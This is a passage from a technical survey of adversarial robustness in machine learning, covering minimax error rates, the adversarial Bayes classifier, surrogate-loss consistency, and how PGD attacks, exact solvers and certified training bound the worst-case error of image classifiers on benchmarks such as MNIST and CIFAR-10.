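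For squared error, the bound on the $L_2$ distance from the network to its target is less useful. With the same $\beta$ and $d$, it is of order $n^{-2/9}+r\,n^{1/3}$. The first term shrinks more slowly than the minimax rate, and the second grows with the sample size, reaching about $22r$ at $n=10{,}000$. Because this is only an upper bound, the actual error need not grow, and the result leaves open whether these networks attain the minimax rate.

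Hassani and Javanmard (2024) give exact formulas for random features regression, which uses a simpler two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so adversarial training fits only the output weights. As *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* summarises their results, risk without an attack is lowest when the model has more parameters than it needs to fit the data. Under stronger attacks, such large models no longer attain the lowest adversarial risk. Hassani and Javanmard call this the curse of overparametrization. These models do not interpolate the training data, so the damage cannot be caused by fitting the labels exactly. The formulas assume Gaussian inputs and noise.

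### Images with 3,072 dimensions

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each. If we treat each image as a point in a cube of that dimension and assume only a bounded slope ($\beta=1$), the sample term of the minimax rate is

$$50{,}000^{-2/3074}\approx0.99 .$$

Reducing it to 0.5 would take about $10^{463}$ images. The attack term is no more informative. Changing every pixel value by 8 on the 0–255 scale gives a Euclidean perturbation of about 1.74 after pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so $r^2$ is about 3. If the labels lay between $-1$ and 1, a model that always predicts 0 would have a squared error of at most 1.

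The rate is slow because the class contains every function of bounded slope on the cube, including functions that vary independently in thousands of directions. Trained networks classify photographs far better than this worst case would allow, so the photographs and their labels must have more structure. For example, the photographs may lie near a set of much lower dimension. But even in 30 dimensions the sample term would be about 0.5, so a useful benchmark for images would have to assume more than low dimension and bounded slope.

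## Classification as a game between classifier and attacker

Classification error counts wrong labels, whereas squared error measures how far a prediction is from the truth. This difference leads to a different theory of robustness, in which the classifier and the attacker are players with opposite aims. The data distribution is assumed to be known, and the goal is to find the classifier that makes the fewest errors under attack.

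### The adversarial Bayes classifier

With two classes, labelled $1$ and $-1$, a classifier amounts to the set $A$ of inputs that it labels $1$. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of the two classes, each scaled by how common the class is, and let $B_\varepsilon(x)$ be the closed ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$. The attacker causes an error on a positive input if the ball around it reaches outside $A$, and on a negative input if the ball touches $A$. The adversarial classification error is therefore

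$$R_\varepsilon(A)=P_+\{x: B_\varepsilon(x)\not\subset A\}+P_-\{x: B_\varepsilon(x)\cap A\neq\emptyset\}.$$

Without an attack, the Bayes classifier makes the fewest errors by choosing the more likely class at each input separately. This method fails under attack because the error at one input depends on the labels the classifier assigns throughout the ball around it. The set with the smallest $R_\varepsilon$ is the adversarial Bayes classifier, the robust optimum for classification error.

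Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, prove that such a set exists for perturbations in any norm, if at least one class has a density. (Their original conference paper left out the density assumption.) This needs proof because a sequence of better and better classifiers might have finer and finer patterns and no limit. They also show that $A$ can be chosen so that each of its points lies in some ball of radius $\varepsilon$ inside $A$. A point of $A$ outside all such balls, such as an isolated point or one on a thin spike, doesn't help classify any positive input correctly under attack, so relabelling it cannot raise the error.

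Frank and Niles-Weed remove the density assumption in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023). García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim extend the result to more than two classes in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023), if classifiers may output probabilities. They also point out that the minimum error can depend on whether the attacker may move an input by exactly $\varepsilon$ or only by less. If the data consist of one positive and one negative point 1 apart, an attacker who can move each by exactly 0.5 can make them coincide, and the minimum error is one half. If every move must be shorter than 0.5, the minimum error is zero. For any given distribution, the two versions have the same minimum error for all but countably many values of $\varepsilon$.

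### Swapping the order of play

In adversarial training the attacker moves second, with full knowledge of the classifier. Suppose instead that the attacker commits first, by choosing perturbed versions $Q_+$ and $Q_-$ of the two class distributions, with no mass moved farther than $\varepsilon$. The classifier then picks the more likely class at each point and errs only where the two overlap. Moving second can only help a player, so the error in this order is at most the error in the original order. The minimax theorem for classification establishes that the two are equal:

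$$\min_A R_\varepsilon(A)=\max_{Q_+,\,Q_-}\int\min(q_+,q_-),$$

where $q_+$ and $q_-$ are the densities of the perturbed classes. Pydi and Jog first proved this in 2021 for classes with densities, and Frank and Niles-Weed extended it to general distributions. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove the corresponding theorem for a wide range of surrogate losses.

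The best attack makes the two classes overlap as much as possible, and the best classifier is a Bayes classifier for the perturbed classes. Similarly, in the bounded normal mean problem, the minimax estimator was the Bayes rule for the least favourable prior. But in classification the attacker can only perturb a known distribution, so the solution is a robust optimum and not a minimax estimator.

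Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with variance 1 in every direction, $\|\mu\|=2$ and a Euclidean perturbation radius of 0.5. Without an attack, the best classifier is the sign of $\mu^\top x$. Both centres are two standard deviations from its boundary, so its error is $\Phi(-2)\approx2.3\%$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If the attacker commits to moving every input by 0.5 towards the other class, the centres end up 1.5 standard deviations from the boundary. The best response is still the sign of $\mu^\top x$, now with error $\Phi(-1.5)\approx6.7\%$, so no classifier can have a lower error under the worst attack. The linear rule achieves this error even against an attacker who sees the classifier first, because the attacker can push an input at most 0.5 towards the boundary. The same rule is therefore optimal with and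 without an attack, so robustness does not reduce clean accuracy in this example.

This coincidence requires equally common classes. In one dimension, Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, derives a condition for a boundary point $a$ with the positive region on its right:

$$p_+(a+\varepsilon)=p_-(a-\varepsilon),$$

where the densities include the class frequencies. If only 10% of the inputs in the example were positive, the best boundary along the direction of $\mu$ would be at 0.55 without an attack and at 0.73 with one.

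Frank and Niles-Weed also show that every optimal attack is optimal against every optimal classifier. They suggest that this may explain transfer attacks, in which perturbations computed for one network also fool another. They propose optimising the classifier and the attack at the same time, although simple alternating updates can cycle without converging.

In equilibrium, the attacker moves even inputs that cannot cross the boundary, which keeps the linear rule optimal. Moving only the inputs within 0.5 of the boundary, each just far enough to cross, would be enough to fool the linear rule, but a classifier that anticipated this could relabel the narrow strips where those inputs land. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study a game that penalises the attacker for perturbing inputs, so moving inputs that cannot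 cross is not worthwhile. They prove that this game has no equilibrium when both players are deterministic, and that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one.

### Three classes and probabilistic classifiers

With a fixed radius and two classes, randomising gives the classifier no advantage. García Trillos and colleagues show that applying almost any threshold to an optimal probabilistic classifier gives an optimal deterministic one. This can fail with three classes.

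Three equally likely inputs, one from each class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1, and the attacker can move each input by up to 0.55. The attacker can move any two inputs to the midpoint between them, but cannot move all three to the same point, because the centre of the triangle is 0.577 from each corner. A deterministic classifier has to choose one class at each midpoint, so at least one input in each pair is vulnerable. At most one of the three is therefore safe, and the error is at least $2/3$. A probabilistic classifier can reduce the error to $1/2$ by giving two classes probability $1/2$ each wherever the attacker could have moved an input from either class. The attacker can guarantee an error of at least $1/2$ by moving each input to either of its two midpoints with equal probability.

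In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) prove that attacks of this kind are optimal in general. With $K$ classes, the attacker can divide the data into groups with at most one point from each class and move the points in each group to a common location. Choosing the groups is a multimarginal optimal transport problem, which matches points from several distributions at the lowest total cost. Its solution gives the attack, and the solution of its dual gives the classifier.

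### Other norms and unequal variances

For equally common Gaussian classes with covariance $\Sigma$, an optimal attack shifts each class by a single vector, $-z$ for the positive class and $z$ for the negative one. The smallest possible error is $\Phi(-m)$, where

$$m=\min_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\mu-z)\big\|_2 .$$

The best classifier is the sign of $(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ for the minimising $z$, if the attacker cannot make the two centres coincide. In the first example $z$ pointed along $\mu$, so the direction of the rule stayed the same, but usually it changes.

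Let one feature have mean $\sqrt3$ and 100 others have mean 0.1, all with variance 1, so that $\|\mu\|$ is again 2. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can cancel all the weak features, so the best robust rule ignores them, as in the two-class model of Tao and colleagues. To vary the covariance, let one feature have mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and another have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. Without an attack, the best rule gives the second feature almost seven times the weight of the first. Under a Euclidean attack of radius 0.5, the best weights are nearly equal, because the second feature is precise but easy to shift.

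| Example | Rule | Clean error | Error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal variances, Euclidean radius 0.5 | Best with and without attack | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 100 weak features, maximum-norm radius 0.2 | Best without attack | 2.3% | 20.4% |
| | Best under attack | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Unequal variances, Euclidean radius 0.5 | Best without attack | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| | Best under attack | 3.1% | 12.1% |

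With unlimited data, adversarial training of a linear classifier finds the best robust rule in all of these cases. For coefficients $w$, the margin after the worst attack, $y\,x^\top w-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, is normal with mean $\mu^\top w-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. Cross-entropy is a decreasing convex function of the margin, so its expectation falls when the mean rises or the variance shrinks. The minimizing $w$ therefore has the largest possible ratio of mean to standard deviation, and this ratio also determines the classification error. The bias that label noise caused in linear regression has no counterpart here.

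### Learning the rule from a sample

Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, consider Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions with $\|\mu\|=\sqrt d$ and noise with a standard deviation of order $d^{1/4}$ in each coordinate. A single training example is enough to reach a clean error of 1%. But against an attacker who can change every coordinate by a small constant $\varepsilon$, the number of examples that any method needs grows like $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic factor.

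The reason is that errors in estimating $\mu$ mostly cancel in a clean prediction, but an attacker can exploit every one of them. Flipping the sign of the negative examples and averaging all $n$ examples gives an estimate of $\mu$ with an error of about $d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$ in each coordinate. The attacker can therefore have a total effect of order $\varepsilon\,d\cdot d^{1/4}/\sqrt n$. This effect outweighs the signal, which is of order $d$, unless $n$ is at least of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$.

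Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give the minimax rate for the excess error, the amount by which the adversarial error exceeds $\Phi(-m)$. Over Gaussian problems with the same $m$, it is of order

$$e^{-(1/2+o(1))\,m^2}\ \frac dn ,$$

where $o(1)$ vanishes as $m$ grows. Their method attains this rate by estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and inserting the estimates into the formula for the best rule, much like the two-stage estimator of Xing and colleagues for regression. It does not minimise a perturbed training loss.

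Measuring how far adversarial training falls short at realistic sample sizes requires exact constants. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, derive them for Gaussian classes when $n$ and $d$ grow in a fixed ratio. Their main tool is the Gaussian comparison theorem that also gave the exact risk in linear regression. Applying it to the example with $\|\mu\|=2$ and Euclidean radius 0.5 shows a large gap.

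Suppose some linear classifier through the origin has every training input on the correct side of its boundary and more than 0.5 away from it. Scaling up its coefficients then drives the perturbed cross-entropy towards zero. Adversarial training approaches the classifier with the largest margin, as does ordinary training, so the training radius has no effect. For large $n$ and $d$, such a classifier exists when there are fewer than about six examples per dimension. The table compares the resulting errors under attack with those of a classifier that uses the average of the sign-flipped examples as its coefficients.

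| Examples per dimension | Adversarial training, radius 0.5 | Averaging | Best rule with $\mu$ known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.4% | 9.9% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 13.6% | 7.3% | 6.7% |

In this limit, the averaging rule is minimax over all $\mu$ of length 2. If the attacker moves every input by 0.5 against the direction of the average, no method has a lower mean error over all directions of $\mu$ than the averaging rule.

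Adversarial training can match this with a larger training radius. When the radius is just below the length of the average vector, the best coefficients are close to zero. Cross-entropy is nearly linear there, so minimising it gives the direction of the average. The required radius is about 2.24 with one example per dimension and 2.05 with five, both more than four times the attacker's radius. Averaging works this well only because all the variances are equal. With unequal variances, it would generally converge to the wrong direction.

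### When a convex loss misses the optimum

Li and Telgarsky's example showed that when classifiers can be nonlinear, a nearly optimal perturbed cross-entropy no longer guarantees few errors. Suppose a classifier predicts $1$ when its score $f(x)$ is positive, and the loss is a decreasing function $\phi$ of $y f(x)$. The loss is consistent if every sequence of scores whose expected loss approaches the minimum also has a classification error that approaches the minimum. Every convex loss with a negative slope at zero is consistent without an attack, but Meunier and colleagues proved in 2022 that no convex loss is consistent for all distributions under attack.

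Frank and Niles-Weed adapt the standard counterexample from that work. The labels are coin flips, the inputs are spread evenly over a ball, and the attacker's radius equals the ball's diameter, so any input can move to the position of any other. The lowest possible error is one half, which a constant prediction achieves, and a score of 0 everywhere minimises any convex loss. If the score is instead 0.01 at the centre and $-0.01$ everywhere else, the attacker can move negative inputs to the centre and positive inputs away from it, so the classifier is always wrong. Its perturbed cross-entropy is still only $\log(1+e^{0.01})\approx0.698$, barely above the minimum of $\log2\approx0.693$. Shrinking 0.01 towards 0 brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

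The trouble comes from scores near zero. According to Frank and Niles-Weed, a loss is consistent under attack for every distribution if and only if

$$\inf_\alpha\ \tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)\ <\ \phi(0).$$

Convex losses violate this condition because the two sides are equal for them. The $\rho$-margin loss, $\min(1,\max(1-\alpha/\rho,0))$, satisfies it. When both labels are equally likely, a score of 0 has a loss of 1 and a score of $\rho$ has an average loss of only one half, so low-loss classifiers avoid scores near zero. But the $\rho$-margin loss is not convex, and its gradient is zero on misclassified inputs, so they don't contribute to gradient updates during training.

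Even convex losses are consistent under attack for many distributions. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) proves that if the inputs have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attack is also consistent under attack exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is "unique up to degeneracy". This definition treats two optimal sets as the same if every set between their intersection and their union is also optimal.

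An example from Frank shows which differences don't matter under the definition. Negative inputs fill the interval from $-1/4$ to $1/4$, positive inputs fill the rest of the interval from $-1$ to $1$, and the attack radius is $1/8$. Labelling everything positive is optimal, with an error of 10%. Relabelling any part of the interval from $-1/8$ to $1/8$ as negative doesn't change the error, because the attacker can still move negative inputs out of it and cannot move positive inputs into it. In the coin-flip example, by contrast, "all positive" and "all negative" are both optimal, but most sets between them are not.

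Frank also proves that uniqueness holds if and only if some optimal attack leaves no region where the perturbed classes are exactly evenly mixed. In an evenly mixed region, a score of zero minimises a convex loss, so tiny changes in the score can produce any pattern of labels while barely increasing the loss. For two equally common Gaussian classes in one dimension with the same variance, uniqueness holds as long as the radius is less than half the distance between the centres. With centres at $-2$ and $2$, it therefore holds at a radius of 0.5. If the classes have the same centre but different variances, it holds at every radius. But Frank cites a distribution for which the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique and uniqueness under attack still fails at every positive radius. Nobody has found a general criterion for checking uniqueness on realistic data.

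### Convergence when every classifier is allowed

Training uses a finite sample, so we also need to know whether the game's solution on the sample approaches its solution on the true distribution. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) prove convergence results for the game in which the classifier may be any measurable function that outputs class probabilities. Their attacker faces a penalty that increases smoothly with the distance it moves an input, such as $(\text{distance}/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$, rather than a fixed radius.

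They avoid a fixed radius because the minimum error can then jump. In their example, each of three classes has a single input, and the radius is just large enough for the attacker to move all three inputs to the same point, so the smallest possible error is $2/3$. If one input moves even slightly farther away, the attacker can no longer bring all three together, and the error drops to $1/3$. Small sampling errors could cause similar jumps.

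With the smoother cost, as the sample grows, the optimal classifiers and attacks have a subsequence that converges to an optimal pair for the true distribution. Kim and Kwon also prove two central limit theorems for the smallest adversarial risk attainable on a sample of size $n$. In the first, the difference between this risk and its expected value, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, approaches a normal distribution. The expected value may differ from the true minimum risk, so the theorem alone does not justify a confidence interval for that minimum. The second theorem avoids this problem by adding random noise to the inputs, but it applies to the minimum risk for the noisy data. Both theorems assume that a certain dual problem has a unique solution. For two classes, Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness when each class has a density and a connected support, except in a degenerate case where the optimal attack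 pairs all the mass of one class with all the mass of the other.

They also bound how much the adversarial risk of the classifier that is optimal on the sample exceeds the true minimum. In $d \geq 3$ dimensions, the bound shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, or faster if the data are bounded and have a lower effective dimension. At the size and dimension of CIFAR-10, $n^{-1/d}$ is about 0.996, so this rate is as uninformative as the minimax rate for regression.

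Convergence is this slow because the theorems allow every measurable classifier, and they do not cover networks of a fixed size. As in regression, an unrestricted model can fit every training label when the balls around the inputs do not overlap. They do not overlap in the Gaussian example with 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 training examples, where two inputs are typically about 45 apart. Averaging, which is restricted to linear classifiers, still comes close to the optimal error with the same sample.

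## How well training finds the worst perturbation

In the classification games, the attacker always finds the worst perturbation. A formula gives this perturbation for linear models, but not for deep networks. Most deep networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. Finding the exact worst perturbation for such a network is NP-hard (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). Training therefore replaces the worst loss with a quantity that is easier to compute, which can be lower or higher than the true value.

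### Lower and upper bounds for two neurons

Let an attacker choose two numbers $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ between $-1$ and $1$, and let a network have two neurons,

$$h_1=\max(0,\ 1+\delta_1+\delta_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\ -1-3\delta_1+\delta_2).$$

The prediction is $h_1+h_2$ and the correct value is 0, so the absolute error is also $h_1+h_2$. The error is 1 without an attack. It is a convex function of the perturbation, so its maximum is at a corner of the square. The error is 4 at $(-1,1)$, 3 at $(1,1)$ and 1 at each of the other two corners, so the exact worst-case loss is 4.

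A PGD attack that starts from the clean input misses the true maximum. Only the first neuron is active there, so the gradient points towards $(1,1)$. The attack stops at that corner with a loss of 3, because every small step away lowers the loss. With random starts and small steps, the attack reaches the true maximum from one third of the square and the false peak from about 63%. In the remaining 4%, both neurons output zero, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. Repeating the attack from ten random starts would miss the maximum less than 2% of the time. The loss PGD finds is always a lower bound on the worst loss.

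Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives an upper bound by computing the range of each neuron separately and passing these ranges to the next layer. Both neurons can reach 3, so the bound is 6. No perturbation attains it, because the first neuron reaches 3 only when $\delta_1=1$ and the second only when $\delta_1=-1$.

A convex relaxation keeps track of the shared inputs. If a neuron's weighted sum $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, then its output is at most $u(z-l)/(u-l)$, the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Adding these lines for the two neurons gives

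$$h_1+h_2\ \le\ 3-0.375\,\delta_1+1.125\,\delta_2\ \le\ 4.5 .$$

For the two-neuron network, the lower bound is 3, the exact worst loss is 4, the relaxation bound is 4.5 and the interval bound is 6. Adversarial training minimises the lower bound, averaged over the training data, and certified training minimises an upper bound. Either can pick the wrong model. If a second network has a worst loss of 3.5 and PGD finds it, adversarial training selects the two-neuron network, because its apparent worst loss is 3 even though its true worst loss is 4. Interval training ranks a linear model with a worst loss of 5 above the two-neuron network, because interval bounds are exact for a single linear layer, so the comparison is between 5 and 6.

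### PGD against exact solvers

On small networks, exact solvers can measure how much PGD misses. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) gave a variable to each ReLU that could change state within the perturbation set. The variable is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not, and a solver searches over the combinations. Many neurons cannot change state, which keeps the search manageable. Letting the variables take fractional values gives the convex relaxation above.

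For an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, PGD found an error on 9.03% of test images at a maximum-norm radius of 0.1. The exact figure was 9.74%, so PGD missed about one vulnerable image in fourteen. The gap grew with the radius across four networks with the same convolutional architecture, each given certified training for a different radius.

| Radius | Errors found by PGD | Exact errors |
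| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the perturbation set. The solver took an average of 136 seconds per image on an adversarially trained version of the same architecture, compared with 3.5 seconds on the certified version at radius 0.1, because 546 neurons could change state instead of 121. For the adversarially trained network, some images also timed out, so its true error is known only to lie between 4.21% and 7.21%.

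Other attacks can also find perturbations that PGD misses, though they can't prove that no worse one exists. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared several attacks on three MNIST networks, using Euclidean perturbations at five radii. The strongest version of PGD tested overestimated robust accuracy by 10.11% on average and 50.4% in the worst case, relative to the lowest figure from any of the attacks.

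The gap can also be very small. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), PGD succeeded on 12% of inputs for one network and 10% for another at a radius of 0.1. Verifiers left at most 12% of inputs unproven, so the lower and upper bounds for the first network matched to the nearest percentage point.

### Attacked and certified accuracy

For larger networks, researchers bound the true robust accuracy from above and below. The upper bound is attacked accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. The usual attack is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the correct answer.

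*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) measured both on CIFAR-10 with the same seven-layer architecture. Each trained a certified network partly to imitate an adversarially trained one. The radii below are on the 0–255 pixel scale, and the accuracies are percentages.

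| Radius | Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Adversarially trained (De Palma) | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| 2 | Certified (De Palma) | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| 2 | Certified (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 8 | Adversarially trained (De Palma) | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| 8 | Certified (De Palma) | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |
| 8 | Certified (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

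De Palma's certified figures cover the first 500 test images. At radius 8, the bracket for the certified network of Melis and colleagues is less than one percentage point wide, so its worst-case accuracy is nearly known. The adversarially trained network's bracket runs from 0 to about 42%. A certified accuracy of zero means only that the verifier could not prove robustness for any image within 600 seconds, so the network may still be robust on some images.

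Certified training therefore makes a network's robustness easier to verify but greatly lowers its clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network that Melis and colleagues used as the teacher at radius 8 had a clean accuracy of 73.55%, about 20 points above the certified student's. The teacher's accuracy under attack was 41.99%, so its true robust accuracy is at most about six points higher than the student's, and may not be higher at all.

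One might expect tighter upper bounds to give better networks, but in practice training with interval bounds has beaten training with tighter relaxations. De Palma attributes this to the smoother and more continuous objective that loose bounds produce. The best recent methods mix the two kinds of bound, for example as

$$(1-\alpha)\,\text{PGD loss}+\alpha\,\text{interval loss}.$$

In the two-neuron example, $\alpha=1/3$ gives exactly 4, the true worst loss. But the right weight varies between inputs and changes during training, so the mixture is neither a lower nor an upper bound in general. It is used only for training, and any guarantees have to come from a separate verifier afterwards. When Melis and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ on a set of small photographs, accuracy on both clean and attacked images rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

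Progress at the larger radius has been slow. Melis and colleagues list 35.28% certified accuracy for plain interval training at radius 8, barely half a point below their own result. SortNet, a specialised architecture that limits how much its outputs can change with the input, reaches 40.39%, so part of the shortfall may come from ReLU networks themselves. Kaulen and colleagues tuned older and newer methods with the same automated search and also found that performance at this radius had stalled. They add that researchers commonly choose training settings on the test set. Every method they compared did worse when they chose the settings on separate images, so published figures tend to overstate how well certified networks would do on new data.

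Verifiers are still improving, including for Euclidean perturbations, where *SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports a much narrower gap between proven bounds and PGD.

### When gradients mislead the attack

An attack can fail because no harmful perturbation exists or because the search missed one. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists masked gradients, badly conditioned search problems and weak attacks as reasons a network can look robust when it isn't.

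Simply rescaling a network's class scores can mask its gradients without changing its predictions. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a lead of 2 over the other class. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to this lead has size about 0.12, which is large enough for an attack to use. Multiplying both class scores by 100 changes no prediction for any input, so the true robustness stays the same. But the lead is now 200, and the slope has size about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so PGD stays at its starting point. Nonzero gradients can also be misleading. If the loss surface is jagged, the gradient describes it only over distances much smaller than the perturbation radius.

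An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which matters more during training than during testing. Training can reduce this bound by making the worst perturbation less harmful, but also by making it harder for the attack to find. Making it harder to find does not help when training minimises an upper bound instead.

Single-step adversarial training can fall far short of finding the worst perturbation. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one gradient-sign step per image, at a radius of 8. At the end of training, it classified 75.43% of clean test images correctly and 94.22% of images perturbed by the same single-step attack, so the attack raised its accuracy. Ten-step PGD reduced the accuracy to 1.49%, and a version with adaptive steps reduced it to zero.

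In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) traces this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, to shortcuts that let the network resist the training attack without becoming robust. The failure begins when "abnormal" training perturbations, which do not mislead the network, become more common. Suppressing them can prevent it.

### Raising the loss or causing errors

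Even a perfect search can miss errors if it maximises the wrong quantity. Robey and colleagues object that the attacker in adversarial training maximises cross-entropy, although the aim of an attack is to change the predicted class. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, but whether the model makes an error also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

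An example similar to theirs has ten classes and two available perturbations. The first lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.11, with 0.09 on one other class and 0.10 on each of the remaining eight. The prediction is still correct, and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log 0.11\approx2.21$. The second gives the correct class 0.49 and one other class 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only about 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first perturbation and causes no error.

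Their remedy gives the two players different objectives. For each wrong class $j$, the attacker maximises

$$f_j(x+\delta)-f_y(x+\delta),$$

the lead of that class's score over the score of the correct class $y$, and then keeps the perturbation with the largest lead. If this lead is positive, the perturbation causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but at the perturbation that this attacker chose. The equivalence requires an exact maximum for every class, so in a deep network the attack, called BETA, remains a gradient search that can fail.

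Robey and colleagues tested their networks with several attacks. Each result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the table gives the lowest result for each network. "Best" means the checkpoint with the best results on separate validation images, and "last" means the checkpoint at the end of training.

| Training method | Clean, best | Attacked, best | Attacked, last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
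| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

BETA training helped mainly by almost eliminating robust overfitting, the loss of robustness late in training. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong attack objective causes this overfitting. With early stopping, BETA's advantage over ordinary adversarial training shrinks to less than one percentage point at ten steps. BETA also runs a separate search for each of nine wrong classes instead of a single search, so each training step requires about nine times as many gradient steps on the input.

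When used to test trained networks, a 30-step BETA attack came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack on nine leading models. An existing attack that also targets one wrong class at a time did slightly better than BETA on eight of the nine and tied on the other. Attacking each class separately therefore seems to matter more than BETA's other features.

The remedy makes no difference when there are only two classes. Cross-entropy then rises whenever the wrong class's score rises relative to the correct class's, so both attacks produce the same perturbation. BETA training therefore doesn't fix the coin-flip example, in which a classifier is always wrong although its perturbed cross-entropy is almost minimal. That failure comes from the defender's loss, which BETA training doesn't change.

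### One transport map for all samples

PGD searches around each training input separately and uses nothing that it learned from the others. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, link these searches together. They replace the fixed radius with a price $\lambda$ per unit of squared distance, so that the attacker solves

$$\max_T\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell\big(T(z_i)\big)-\lambda\,\|T(z_i)-z_i\|^2\Big],$$

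where the transport map $T$ sends each data point to its perturbed version. This is distributionally robust optimisation with a penalty on the squared $W_2$ distance in place of a hard limit. If the price is high enough, every search has a single peak and gradient ascent solves it exactly. But such a price keeps the perturbations so small that training hardly differs from ordinary fitting. At useful prices, the search has false peaks again.

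An optimal map must be cyclically monotone, which means that no exchange of destinations among the data points can reduce the total squared distance. Otherwise the attacker could produce the same set of perturbed points with a smaller total squared distance. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, separate gradient ascents send $(-1,1)$ to $(2.17,1.98)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(-3.96,-2.00)$. Exchanging the destinations reduces the sum of squared distances from 36.6 to 28.0 without changing the losses. When labels stay fixed, as they do in the image experiments, this reasoning applies only to examples with the same label, because exchanging the destinations of a cat image and a dog image would change their losses.

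Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose two methods that enforce the condition. The first, multi-start particle ascent, alternates gradient steps with reassignment, in which each data point may adopt any other point's destination if that serves the attacker better. They prove that, if the data density is positive everywhere, the attack comes arbitrarily close to the global optimum with probability tending to 1 as the batch grows, because each added data point acts as another starting point. Covering every region of image space that might contain the maximum could take an enormous batch, so the theorem guarantees little for the batch sizes people use.

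The second method represents $T$ as the gradient of a convex function learned by a neural network. By a classical theorem related to Brenier's work on optimal transport, these gradients are exactly the cyclically monotone maps. Cyclical monotonicity is necessary for $T$ to be the worst perturbation, but it is not sufficient, since a map that leaves every point in place is also cyclically monotone.

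On CIFAR-10, with Euclidean perturbations of size 0.5, the methods gave the following accuracies and training times:

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 | not given |
| Standard adversarial | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 | 659 |
| Separate ascents with a price | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 | 1,320 |
| Multi-start | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 | 3,612 |
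| Convex-gradient map | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 | 4,037 |

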